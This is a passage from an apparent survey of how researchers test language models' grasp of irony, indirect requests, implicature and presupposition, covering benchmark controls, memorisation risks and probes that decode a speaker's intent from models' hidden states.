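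The same study shows that a test can mislead badly when its key question always has the same answer. In one story from a standard test of *faux pas*, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible when Jill has only just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew they were new, and in every story the right answer is that the speaker did not know. LLaMA2-70B scored 100 per cent in all but one run and did better than people, while GPT-4 did much worse than people, usually because it answered that the story didn't make this clear.

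Strachan and colleagues then wrote stories in which the speaker clearly knew, or in which the remark gave no clue either way, and asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't. GPT-4 changed its answers to fit the story, but LLaMA2-70B answered both kinds of story in much the same way. It also reported in every case that someone had said something offensive, even when the remark was "Do you know where the bar is?" Its near-perfect score on the earlier stories had come from a tendency to give the same answer, which happened to be correct there.

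Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues added this kind of control to the PragMega irony items. They added 25 new ironic scenarios to the original 25, then wrote a second version of all 50 in which the remark is sincere. In the sincere version of the dress story, the dress fits Lara perfectly. Simon's reply and the four options stay the same, so a model can get both versions right only if it uses the story.

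### A listener who allows for irony

They built these pairs to test a change to the Rational Speech Act model. The basic version can't interpret irony because its literal listener rules out every state in which the utterance is false. In that version, a listener who hears "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard can only conclude that the speaker thinks the weather is amazing.

The usual way round this, as with the thousand-dollar kettle, is to assume that the speaker is expressing a feeling. But the feeling has to be specified for each setting, and a speaker's motive is often unclear. The teacher in the "really sharp" item might be joking, venting frustration or checking that the principal is listening. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues leave the motive out and add a variable r for the speaker's *rhetorical strategy*, such as literal speech, irony or exaggeration. Two equations change (every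 term also depends on the situation, which is left out here):

Literal listener: L₀(w | u, r) ∝ f_r(u, w) · P(w)

Final interpretation: L₁(w | u) = Σ_r P(r | u) · L₁(w | u, r)

The function f_r replaces the rule that an utterance must be true. It takes a value from 0 to 1 according to how well the utterance u fits the state w if the speaker is using strategy r. For "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the function for literal speech is 1 for amazing weather and 0 for terrible weather, and the function for irony reverses these values. The listener interprets the utterance under each strategy, then averages the interpretations, weighted by the probability of each strategy. If irony has a probability of 0.9, the listener is 90 per cent sure that the speaker thinks the weather is terrible.

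In this example the answer depends entirely on how likely the listener thinks irony is, and the equations give no way to calculate that. When the researchers compared their model with people's interpretations of remarks about the weather, they supplied people's ratings of how likely each remark was to be ironic. The model's probabilities were off by 0.123 on average, compared with 0.128 for the older approach based on feelings. On remarks about prices, where the researchers assumed all strategies were equally likely, the older approach was slightly better.

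For the PragMega scenarios, the researchers obtained the probabilities from Mistral-7B-Instruct itself. They asked it whether the speaker was being sincere. They also asked what the speaker meant if the remark was sincere, and what the speaker meant if the remark was the opposite of the intended message. The best version of the method used only the interpretation for the strategy, sincerity or saying the opposite, to which Mistral gave the higher probability.

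On the 50 test scenarios, half of them ironic, this raised the average probability of the correct reading from 0.73 to 0.85 and lowered that of the opposite reading from 0.24 to 0.13. The combined probability of the two distractors started at only 0.02 and fell to 0.01, so there was hardly any word-overlap error to remove.

The average combines a gain on ironic scenarios, where the probability of the correct reading rose from 0.48 to above 0.8, with a loss on sincere ones, where it fell from 0.95 to 0.77. Mistral overestimated the probability of irony, giving it an average of 0.45 even when the speaker was sincere. In a conversation where fewer than about a quarter of the remarks are ironic, the unmodified model would do better overall, even if the new method recognized every ironic remark.

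Another check casts doubt on how much the reasoning about speakers contributed. The full pragmatic listener also uses Mistral's guess at the meaning from the story alone. Anyone who reads that Lara's dress is far too long, for example, can guess that she needs a shorter one before Simon speaks. When the researchers replaced Mistral's guess with equal probabilities for all four options, the correct reading fell from 0.80 to 0.44 in one version of the method.

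### Requests that look like statements

A model could do well on a test of indirect requests by treating every remark as a hint. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, guarded against this with 120 pairs of situations in which someone says the same thing. In the first situation of one pair, a woman getting ready to go out asks her husband about the weather, and he says, "It's nice outside." In the second, the husband has been lying on the sofa all weekend, and she says it to him to suggest that they go out. The answer options always included the correct reading for each situation in the pair, along with two random ones.

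Eleven of the twelve models scored higher when the speaker meant the words directly, by 32 percentage points on average. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model. It scored 72 per cent overall and GPT-4 scored 71, but GPT-4 scored 85 per cent on direct uses and 58 on indirect ones, whereas Claude 3 Opus scored 69 and 75. The 52 people in the study scored 75 and 80, a pattern much closer to Claude's. Several models beat people on the direct uses, probably because they seldom interpreted a remark as a hint.

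The indirect uses included requests, promises, and expressions of feeling such as praise. Requests were the hardest for people and for nearly every model. People got 72 per cent of them right, compared with 63 for Claude 3 Opus and 38 for Mistral-large. Expressions of feeling were the easiest, at 91 per cent for people and 75 for Mistral-large. Koo and colleagues attribute this pattern to a heavy reliance on literal meaning: the models tend to give a non-literal reading only when the literal one doesn't make sense in the situation. "It's nice outside" makes sense as a report on the weather, but "Cheolsu is a chef" is false if the speaker is praising a friend's cooking.

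That explanation is plausible, but many of the expressions of feeling were also common Korean idioms, such as calling delicious food "honey-flavoured". A model could learn those as vocabulary. The study also can't show whether models rely on the grammatical form of a sentence, because every remark in it was a statement. Testing that would require comparing statements with questions and commands that make the same request.

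The answer key is questionable in places. In one item, a restaurant employee tells people waiting outside, "It's sold out." The official answer is that the employee is suggesting they eat elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models took the remark as information, so it is hard to call the models wrong. By contrast, when someone pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised a request. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) similarly argues that people may not be able to interpret less conventional hints without enough context, and adds pictures of the situation to its test items.

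GPT-4 had looked much better at hints in the study by Strachan and colleagues, where models had to explain in their own words what a speaker meant and what the speaker wanted someone to do. GPT-4 did better than people, GPT-3.5 did about as well and LLaMA2-70B did worse. The GPT models did no worse on six newly written hints, so they had probably not just memorised the published ones. But every item in that test was a hint, so a model could not lose marks for looking for one. A model can lose marks for this on the Korean pairs, though they also differ in language and format.

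Indirect requests still cause trouble for much newer models when they have to act. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reworded instructions to agents that search and manage email. Indirect wording lowered performance in all six combinations of model and email system, significantly in five. Even GPT-5.6 Terra, which did best with the original wording, did worse with indirect wording. The agents may have understood the requests but had less to search with, because the indirect versions seldom kept the original main verb as their own main verb and often dropped it altogether.

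### Which kinds remain hardest

Sato and colleagues ran five of the PragMega tasks on six models from 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Polite lies | Indirect requests | Metaphor | Broken maxims | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 93 | 88 | 76 | 69 |
| Phi-4 | 88 | 84 | 79 | 65 | 74 |
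| Qwen2.5 14B | 90 | 76 | 69 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 80 | 81 | 56 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 78 | 59 | 52 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 78 | 55 | 52 | 40 |

Irony and broken maxims were the two hardest tasks for every model. They were also the hardest for the 2022 models, apart from humour, which Sato and colleagues left out. All the irony items are ironic, so a model that tended to reverse the meaning of remarks would have scored higher. The low scores therefore suggest that these models took too many remarks literally, as Mistral did.

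Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's irony score from 69 to 86 per cent but lowered the scores of Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B. The test has only 25 irony scenarios, so GPT-4o's gain is about four scenarios. The gain might also reflect a greater tendency to label remarks ironic, which the test can't detect because it includes no sincere remarks. The same caution applies to the further gains that Sato and colleagues got from prompts explaining pragmatic theory.

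The best recent models have largely closed these gaps on short items. In 2022, text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline for a joke 55 per cent of the time. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got every item right on a Slovene version of the humour task, while smaller open models scored as low as 42 per cent. In the study by Cao and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash also outscored native English speakers on irony and broken maxims. The models in that study did much worse on television dialogue, so for leading models the setting now seems to matter more than the kind of non-literal speech.

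Sarcasm, which is usually irony with a target, also depends on what people in a given place find normal. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) points out that a reader has to compare the speaker's literal judgement with how people would usually judge the situation to recognise sarcasm. *RAM-SD* (2026) says that large language models perform best at detecting sarcasm, but that their results vary with the wording of the prompt and that they struggle with cultural nuance.

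Some irony can't be understood by reversing the remark. *Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 1,200 posts, in six languages, that sound absurd but have a hidden point. One writer claims to admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalism so much that they bought all the merchandise. The writer is mocking people who express their politics by buying things, which a reader can't work out by reversing the statement or without knowing who Guevara was. DeepSeek-V3, the best model overall in the study, told such posts from ordinary sentences and plain nonsense 82 per cent of the time.

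Wang and colleagues also asked models to choose the correct explanation of each post. When the options included "none of the above", accuracy dropped steeply, and the best model scored 27 per cent. This version also tests whether a model will reject every explanation offered, so the drop doesn't come only from failing to understand the joke. The commercial models they tested were small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the strongest models of 2026 may well do better.

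## Ruling out surface cues and prior beliefs

A model will correctly answer that Juan isn't coming to Esther's party if it merely associates mentions of work with refusals, predicts that people will turn down most invitations, or was trained on this exchange and its answer. Researchers have to rule out these shortcuts by changing the item until none of them gives the right answer.

| Change | In the party example | What a shortcut would produce |
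|---|---|---|
| Remove the exchange | Ask only whether Juan is coming to a party | The same "no", if the model goes by what is usual |
| Keep the reply, change the question | Esther asks "Will you be in the office on Friday?" | Still "no", if the model goes by the word "work", although Juan now means yes |
| Cancel the implicature | Juan adds "but I'll come straight afterwards" | Still "no" |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Juan adds "My sister has bought a bike" | A new answer, if the model reacts to any extra sentence |

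The sincere versions of ironic remarks work like the second change.

### Words that give the answer away

Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, looked for such cues in presuppositions. "Rose's drawing stunned the audience" presupposes that Rose has a drawing. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current chatbots, to label a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither, and then tested them.

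The researchers then deleted the thing possessed from the first sentence. "Rose stunned the audience" gives no information about drawings, so the right label for "Rose has a drawing" becomes "neither". BERT's accuracy fell from 71 to 62 per cent and RoBERTa's from 65 to 35. Kabbara and Cheung conclude that the models failed to detect the deletion, but BERT's detailed results are more favourable. BERT had originally labelled the second sentence as following from the first in 707 pairs, and it kept that label for only 4 of them. Most of its errors were on pairs that it labelled as contradictions both before and after the deletion.

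Other changes lowered BERT's accuracy on the same set more. It fell to 26 per cent when the researchers swapped the names in the first sentence, so that the two sentences were about different people, and to 52 per cent when they shuffled the words into nonsense. In a sample of items like "It is Helen that talked about Cheryl", BERT was right every time the second sentence contained "no one" and 53 per cent of the time otherwise, apparently because it had learned that "no one" signals a contradiction.

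Some evidence from that period points away from word matching. *NOPE* (2021), which collects presuppositions from naturally occurring English, includes a set of sentences meant to catch models that rely on shared words. RoBERTa and a similar model, DeBERTa, lost much less accuracy on that set than simpler models. But they scored only about 39 per cent on sentences whose presupposition people neither fully accepted nor rejected.

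In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) changed words in test sentences, sometimes in ways that should alter a model's answer and sometimes in ways that should not. "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" suggests that Matt has a wetsuit, but no longer does if "garment" replaces "wetsuit". "If Sarah attends a movie festival, she'll never watch Star Wars again" presupposes that Sarah has seen the film, and still does if "conference" replaces "movie festival". The models' labels broadly matched human judgements, but Azin and colleagues analysed which words influenced the labels and concluded that the models relied on shallow patterns. The largest model had about a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to today's chatbots. Probes can exploit the same kind of pattern, so researchers compare them with a classifier whose only input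 is which words occur.

### Measuring a belief before and after a remark

Beliefs about what is usually true are harder to control for than telltale words, because such beliefs are often correct. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) makes the most thorough attempt so far with ImplicatureX, a dataset of 271 implicatures, each paired with a remark that cancels it. Of the implicatures, 46 are "some, not all" items from recorded phone calls, 31 come from Wall Street Journal articles, 144 are short written exchanges (mostly from earlier tests), and 50 come from natural conversation in the same phone recordings.

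In one example, Bo asks whether Aya needs help with anything, and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Aya implies that Bo could help by buying them. Aya can cancel the implicature by adding, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now."

Let b be the implied belief, c the context, u the remark that implies it and u× the cancelling remark. P is the probability that the model gives to the belief being true. The researchers define three tests:

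Recognition: P(b | c, u) > P(not b | c, u)

Cancellation: P(b | c, u, u×) < P(b | c, u)

Belief update: both conditions hold for the same item

To estimate P, the researchers asked each model whether the interpretation was true or false, presenting the two options in both orders. They read the probabilities directly from open models. For OpenAI's models, they collected ten answers and used the share that were "True". If a model answers "True" eight times out of ten before Aya's second remark and six times after it, it passes all three tests, even though it still usually answers that Bo should buy the drinks. The researchers therefore treat passing the tests as necessary for understanding but perhaps not sufficient.

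For comparison, 90 people rated the likelihood of each implied belief from 1 to 7. Nobody saw the same item both with and without the cancelling remark. They recognised every "some" implicature, about 90 per cent of those from news articles and written exchanges, and 78 per cent of those from natural conversation. For natural conversation, their ratings fell after 92 per cent of the cancelling remarks, and they passed the joint belief-update test on 72 per cent of items.

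This baseline is probably generous to people. The researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale, then counted an implicature as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' averages. Someone who gave implicatures a 4 and cancelled ones a 2 could get full marks, while an equally cautious model would fail unless it favoured "True" outright. People also practised on six examples, and the software prompted them to try again if they gave an uncancelled implicature a low rating.

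### Right answers without the exchange

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues measured prior beliefs by removing the context and the remark and asking the models whether the implied belief was true. The table gives the percentage of implied beliefs each model accepted, with people's results for comparison.

| | "Some, not all" | News articles | Written exchanges | Natural conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
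| Llama 3.3 70B, exchange removed | 100 | 71 | 88 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exchange shown | 96 | 94 | 77 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4, exchange removed | 94 | 39 | 50 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4, exchange shown | 89 | 90 | 76 | 44 |
| People, exchange shown | 100 | 90 | 91 | 78 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were the two large models that got every "some" item right without the remark. One belief they had to judge was "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", which is a sensible guess about the world, since few general claims hold everywhere. Cho notes that earlier studies of scalar implicature often tested only "some" and "all". If the models' prior beliefs already favour "not all" this strongly, such studies show little about whether a model draws the implicature.

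However, a language model whose prior belief was already correct may still have used the remark. In the Rational Speech Act model, with the same equations as before and α at 1, a listener who is already 90 per cent sure that Alex ate some but not all of the cookies becomes 96 per cent sure on hearing "some". The listener has drawn the implicature, but a true-or-false test would record the same answer before and after. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how far the probability moves, or by choosing items on which the language model starts out undecided.

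GPT-5.4 clearly used the exchanges, since its score on news articles rose from 39 to 90 per cent when it could see the text. Among the largest models in each family, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest on natural conversation, at 60 per cent, but it accepted slightly more of the same beliefs when it couldn't see the conversation. Its score is therefore no evidence that it inferred anything from what the speakers said.

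Some smaller models scored higher. Qwen 3 4B recognised 78 per cent of the natural implicatures, the same as people, and Gemma 3 4B recognised 70 per cent. The right answer in the recognition test is always "True", so a model that agreed with everything would score 100 per cent. Gemma accepted 92 per cent of the beliefs without the conversation.

A model that tends to answer "False" can score low even if it understands what speakers imply. In one natural conversation, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, and the intended implication is that they golf near home. A model that answers "False" may have detected the hint but treated it as too weak. Most of the large models accepted fewer than half of the natural implicatures. The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but it could partly reflect a higher standard for calling something true.

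The control removes both the situation and the remark, so it can't show which of them helped GPT-5.4. A version that removed only the remark would separate their effects. The researchers also didn't ask people to judge the beliefs without the exchange, so people might guess many of them correctly too.

For multiple-choice tests, *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) proposes showing a model only the answer options. A model that doesn't try to infer the missing question should do about as well as one that always picks the most common answer. If it does much better, the options may contain clues, such as a correct answer that is longer or more carefully worded.

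### What happens after a cancelling remark

On natural conversation, the best large model at cancellation was Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning mode on. Its belief fell after 84 per cent of the cancelling remarks, compared with 92 per cent for people. On the joint belief-update test, though, no model in this group scored above 40 per cent, while people scored 72. (Gemma 3 4B, which was so ready to agree, scored 54.)

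Most of that gap comes from the first half of the test, which measured whether the implicature was accepted. Qwen 3 32B accepted 21 of the 50 natural implicatures and lowered its belief in 20 of those after the cancelling remark. People accepted 39 and lowered their ratings for 36 of those. So Qwen was about as good as people at withdrawing an implicature it had accepted, and its joint score mainly reflects how few it accepted.

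The cancellation score is easy to misread on its own because any fall in probability counts, however small. Qwen 3 0.6B rejected every implicature in the dataset and still scored between 46 and 74 per cent on cancellation, while the joint test correctly gave it zero.

A model could pass even the joint test by relying on prior beliefs. In the tax example, the speaker cancels "not all" by adding "I think they all do that now." A model could start from the general belief that few things hold everywhere, then read the second remark literally, without inferring anything from "some". The drinks example is a better test because the words "they must have gotten around to it by now" don't mention Bo, so the model has to work out that Cai no longer needs help.

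Some failures may have nothing to do with implied meaning. The researchers replaced the cancelling remarks with explicit ones, such as "Though, to be clear, I'm not saying that you could help." Scores on natural conversation mostly rose but stayed below 100 per cent. Qwen 3 32B with reasoning went from 84 to 88 per cent, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning from 36 to 50. The researchers suggest the models may have trouble with negation.

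A simpler explanation for GPT-5.4's errors is the scoring. If none of its ten answers was "True" to begin with, the share of "True" answers could not fall. GPT-5.4 with reasoning had accepted only 44 per cent of these implicatures, so 50 per cent may be close to the highest score it could have reached. The open models were scored on exact probabilities, which could nearly always fall, so negation is a more likely cause of their errors.

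Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks, taken at random from the cancelling remarks of other items. After these, GPT-5.4 kept its belief in 96 per cent of natural conversations. They report that it updated correctly only 32 per cent of the time, both after cancelling remarks and after remarks that strengthened the implicature. In their detailed results, the figure for cancelling remarks is 34 or 36 per cent, depending on the measure. They conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them.

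But these percentages measure different things. A model counts as keeping its belief if its probability stays on the same side of the line between true and false, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as no change, even though the same drop would count as a successful cancellation. Qwen 3 0.6B, which answered "False" to everything, got a perfect score for keeping its beliefs. It would be fairer to compare how far the probability falls on each item after the cancelling remark and after the irrelevant one. If the two falls are about the same, the model is probably reacting to the presence of an extra sentence rather than to its meaning.

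### The same words in a different situation

Testing the same sentence in two situations where it implies different things gives stronger evidence, because a model can't answer correctly in both by relying only on the sentence's wording or a general belief. Cho and Kim's *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) does this by changing the question that comes before the sentence. "Some students passed" implies "not all" after "Did all students pass the exam?", but need not after a question about whether any passed.

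Another way is to change what the speaker has been able to see, as in the example of the letters with checks inside. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this contrast to test reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. In the scenarios, a speaker says "some" after inspecting either all the objects or only part of them. A panel of annotators reviewed 24 of the scenarios and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had inspected everything and acceptable whenever the speaker had not.

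Most of the models hardly distinguished between fully and partly informed speakers. The results for Qwen3-32B with reasoning differed by only 4 percentage points between the two. The gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was 84 points with little reasoning and 63 with a lot. A model that merely linked "some" with "not all" would show no gap, so gpt-oss-120b must have used the information about what the speaker knew.

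Qwen's gap may be small partly because it rarely drew the inference. In a separate test, Kou and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Some teenagers criticize Guy" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all teenagers did. Qwen3-32B answered yes for 65 per cent of the sentences without reasoning and 15 per cent with it. Reasoning led to more literal readings of "some" or "or" in 30 of 40 open models and in GPT-5.

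These models did not necessarily miss the implicature. Kou and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and forced it to answer. The share of "not all" answers rose from 36 per cent with no reasoning to 52 per cent after 128 tokens, then fell to 1 per cent by the end of its reasoning. The model often gave the implied reading at first and then dropped it, typically after reasoning that "some" is strictly compatible with "all".

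That pattern also affects how to interpret the cancellation scores. Kou and colleagues ran the "some" items from ImplicatureX on Qwen3-8B. With reasoning turned on, recognition fell from 100 to 65 per cent, while cancellation rose from 46 to 94 per cent. A model that had become more literal would plausibly show both changes, so the higher cancellation score need not mean that it tracked the speaker better. The score also seems to depend heavily on how it is measured, since the original study found 83 per cent cancellation for the same model without reasoning, compared with 46 per cent here.

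A tendency to say "yes" can also distort these results. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the implicatures of "some", "or" and similar words 19 points more often, but it also said "yes" 8 points more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. When they reworded the question so that "no" matched the implicature, the model answered "no" 13 points less often with reasoning. Much of its apparent improvement was therefore a shift towards "yes". With reasoning, GPT-5 also said "yes" more often without the speaker's sentence, but it accepted fewer implicatures, so this bias can't explain its move towards literal readings.

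Researchers can also hold the situation fixed and vary the words. Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote five possible remarks for each of 24 situations, including one that breaks none of Grice's maxims. A model that guesses the meaning from the situation alone would interpret all five the same way. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) varies the speaker instead. The model gets similar instructions from two people, one whose hints it can trust and another whose words are reliable only when read literally.

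### Items the models may have seen before

A model that has memorised an item and its answer can pass without interpreting anything. Many tests of implicature have been public for years, and newer ones often reuse them. ImplicatureX takes most of its written exchanges from earlier datasets, although the researchers wrote new cancelling remarks for them. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of tests of reasoning about mental states, warns of this risk and points to ToMBench, whose creators wrote every item themselves. Writing new items protects a test only until it enters the training data of later models.

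There seems to be no direct evidence that models have memorised particular implicature items, but the bilingual test by Cao and colleagues offers an indirect check. Models did much better on its short English scenarios than on its television dialogue. The English scenarios come from PragMega, which has been public for several years. The researchers changed the characters' names and condensed the television scenes to make them harder to recognise. The gap could be due to memorised PragMega answers, or to the television dialogue being harder.

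The Chinese results favour the second explanation. Cao and colleagues adapted the PragMega scenarios into Chinese, so older models are unlikely to have seen those versions. The average score still fell by nearly as much as in English, from 61 per cent on the adapted scenarios to 48 per cent on Chinese television dialogue. Across all the PragMega tasks, the four models from Chinese developers did better on the new Chinese versions than on the English originals. A model might recognise a familiar story in another language, but it could not repeat a memorised English text word for word.

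Kou and colleagues wrote some new items to avoid testing models on ones they had already seen. They also point out that comparing a model's answers to the same item with and without reasoning doesn't depend on whether the model has seen the item before. Changing the situation also helps guard against memorisation. If a model has memorised that Juan's "I have to work" means "no", it will get the party question right and the office question wrong.

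## Decoding a speaker's intent from a model's hidden states

If a model interprets Juan's "I have to work" as a no when the question is about the party and a yes when it is about the office, it must process the two exchanges differently. But its answers don't show whether anything inside it corresponds to "Juan is refusing". Researchers can look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states.

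### Building and testing a probe

Training a probe requires two sets of texts that differ in what the speaker means but are otherwise as similar as possible. For Juan, one set could be exchanges in which he turns something down, and the other exchanges in which he agrees to it. If all the refusals mention work and none of the acceptances do, the probe will learn to detect talk of work.

The researcher then chooses a token and a layer. Each token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token before the model's reply is the natural choice. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, also tried averaging the hidden states of all the tokens, but this gave no better results and was less stable on the longer texts. Researchers don't know in advance which layer will hold the information, so they usually train a separate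 probe at each of several layers.

The simplest probe takes the difference between μ₊, the average hidden state h for refusals, and μ₋, the average for acceptances.

Difference of means: w = μ₊ − μ₋

Score of a new text: s = w · h

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for refusals and (1, 1) for acceptances. The direction w would be (2, 0), so the second number would make no difference. A new exchange with the hidden state (2.5, 4) would score 5, which is above the score of 4 for the point halfway between the two averages, so the probe would label it a refusal.

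Logistic regression instead looks for the direction that best separates the labelled examples:

Probability of a refusal: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Quantity to minimise: −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, and b shifts the boundary between the two. The sum grows quickly when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The last term penalizes large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

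Such accidents are a serious problem because a real hidden state contains thousands of numbers. With only a hundred or so examples, some direction will nearly always separate them perfectly by label, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore often compress the hidden states before training a probe, using *principal component analysis*, which keeps only the directions along which the states vary most. They also test the probe on examples that weren't used to train it, preferably with wording that didn't appear in the training examples.

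Two comparisons help to interpret the probe's score. Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can do by chance, and a bag-of-words baseline, which uses only the words that occur and not their order, shows how well word choice alone predicts the speaker's intent.

### A sender who wants recognition or an evaluation

Kwon's July 2026 study of people who share a finished project includes all of these steps. Its 120 messages present 60 objects, each once with a sender who wants recognition and once with a sender who wants an evaluation. Kwon wrote eight openings for each intent. For example, a sender who wants recognition writes "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," while a sender who wants an evaluation writes "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

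Kwon recorded the hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, just before it began its reply. The probe was a logistic regression on at most 40 principal components. Kwon trained it on seven pairs of openings, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until every pair had been tested.

| Layer (of 36) | Probe | Best of ten runs with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 56% |
| 18 | 94% | 61% |
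| 24 | 100% | 56% |

From layer 24 to the top of the model, the probe's accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or higher. The bag-of-words classifier got 48 per cent on the same test, about the same as guessing. Probes also reached 100 per cent in the other five models, which had up to 14 billion parameters. In the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 99 per cent, so these models learn whatever it detects by predicting text alone.

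These results rest on fewer than 120 independent cases. The 120 messages contain only 16 different openings, all by the same author, and the probe will tend to get messages with the same opening all right or all wrong. Getting all 16 openings right is far better than chance, but is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 17 per cent on new openings. Because messages with the same opening are not independent, the strictest version of the shuffling test would shuffle the labels of whole openings rather than of single messages.

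### Intent that the sender leaves unsaid

"Be blunt" states what the sender wants, so a probe could succeed on these messages by detecting their literal meaning. Kwon therefore tested harder messages that state no preference. "It's a birthday present for my mom" suggests the sender hopes for appreciation, and "it's going in my portfolio" suggests they want scrutiny. The probe was 87 to 95 per cent accurate across the six models and 93 per cent accurate on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. A bag-of-words classifier reached 65 per cent, so the answer was partly predictable from vocabulary alone.

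A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe might have been detecting warmth instead of intent. To check, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each of the two intents. A probe trained on the warm messages identified the intent of the neutral ones 83 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-3B and 63 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 75 to 80 per cent accuracy.

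A probe that measured only warmth would have scored 50 per cent on these tests, so the probes must have learned something else as well. But they scored 100 per cent within the warm messages alone and within the neutral ones alone, so Llama's drop to 63 per cent means that much of what its probe had learned was specific to the warm messages. Kwon calls the intent direction universal but says it shifts with context, and the shift seems to be large for Llama.

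Kwon also tried other pairs of intents, such as wanting to vent about a problem versus wanting to solve it. The table lists the results for each pair.

| What the sender wants | Stated or implied | Probe | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation | Stated | 100% | 46–48% |
| Recognition or evaluation, with an explicit request in both | Stated | 90–100% | 69% |
| To vent or to find a solution | Stated | 97–100% | 79% |
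| Recognition or evaluation | Implied | 87–95% | 65% |
| Support or help | Implied | 71–86% | 57% |

The probes did worse when the sender only implied the intent. The last row shows the weakest result. On 80 messages, the Qwen2.5-7B probe for support or help was right 71 per cent of the time, 14 percentage points above a bag-of-words baseline.

In another test, Kwon applied the probe trained on stated preferences to 23 handwritten messages that didn't follow the template. It classified all of them correctly, including "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". This is encouraging because the probe's training data contained nothing like them. But the sample is small, Kwon wrote the messages, and "wanted to tell someone" comes close to stating the wish. Kwon treats the test only as a check that the result isn't an artefact of the templates.

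### How much the probe depends on wording

Kwon describes the decoding as independent of surface wording, partly because the probe uses the hidden state that follows the closing words, which are the same in both messages of a pair. But that hidden state draws on the whole message, including the opening, and can carry information about exactly which words the sender used. One of Kwon's checks showed this: the probe scored 100 per cent at every layer, including layer 6, when the openings had distinctive words and it had seen all the phrasings in training.

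The probe also scored 100 per cent when Kwon tested it on objects that weren't in its training data, so it wasn't relying on the objects. But the openings were the same in training and testing, so it could still have been relying on their wording.

The test on unseen openings is therefore the one that matters. It rules out a probe that memorised particular words, but not one that learned a group of related words. A bag-of-words classifier treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated, so it will almost certainly fail on a new opening if the openings share few informative words. A language model, however, gives related words related hidden states. A probe could learn to detect talk of faults and criticism, and would then work on new openings even if the model stored nothing about what the sender wanted.

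Kwon also argues that a surface signal would be strong from the earliest layers, whereas the probe's accuracy rises with depth. This is a good argument that the probe doesn't rely on exact words, since the check with distinctive openings shows that they are already decodable at layer 6. It is a weaker argument that the probe doesn't rely on related words. Accuracy could rise with depth in that case too, because the model may need several layers to represent "hear the flaws" and "tell me what's weak" as being about the same thing, and to carry that information to the end of the message.

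A stronger baseline would use *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model produces for each message so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kwon used such a model to classify the replies but not as a baseline for the probe. Training the same logistic regression on embeddings of the full messages, with the same openings left out, would show how much of the result a general-purpose measure of meaning can reproduce. If this classifier also scored close to 100 per cent, the probe would have shown only that a language model's hidden states reflect what the opening was about.

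Even then, an embedding might capture the sender's intent, so besides running the baseline, researchers should also test the probe on messages whose vocabulary suggests the wrong intent. "I already know its flaws, I'm just proud it exists" mentions flaws but asks for recognition, while "I'm proud of it, so tell me what to fix" mentions pride but asks for criticism. If a probe trained on the original openings classified these messages correctly, it could hardly be relying on a set of related words.

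In one of Kwon's experiments, both kinds of message contain explicit requests. The openings that ask for recognition include requests such as "don't give me feedback", so words about criticism appear in both kinds. The probes still scored 90 to 100 per cent. This is probably Kwon's best evidence against simple word associations, but it is only partial, because other words, such as "celebrate", still pointed to the right answer.

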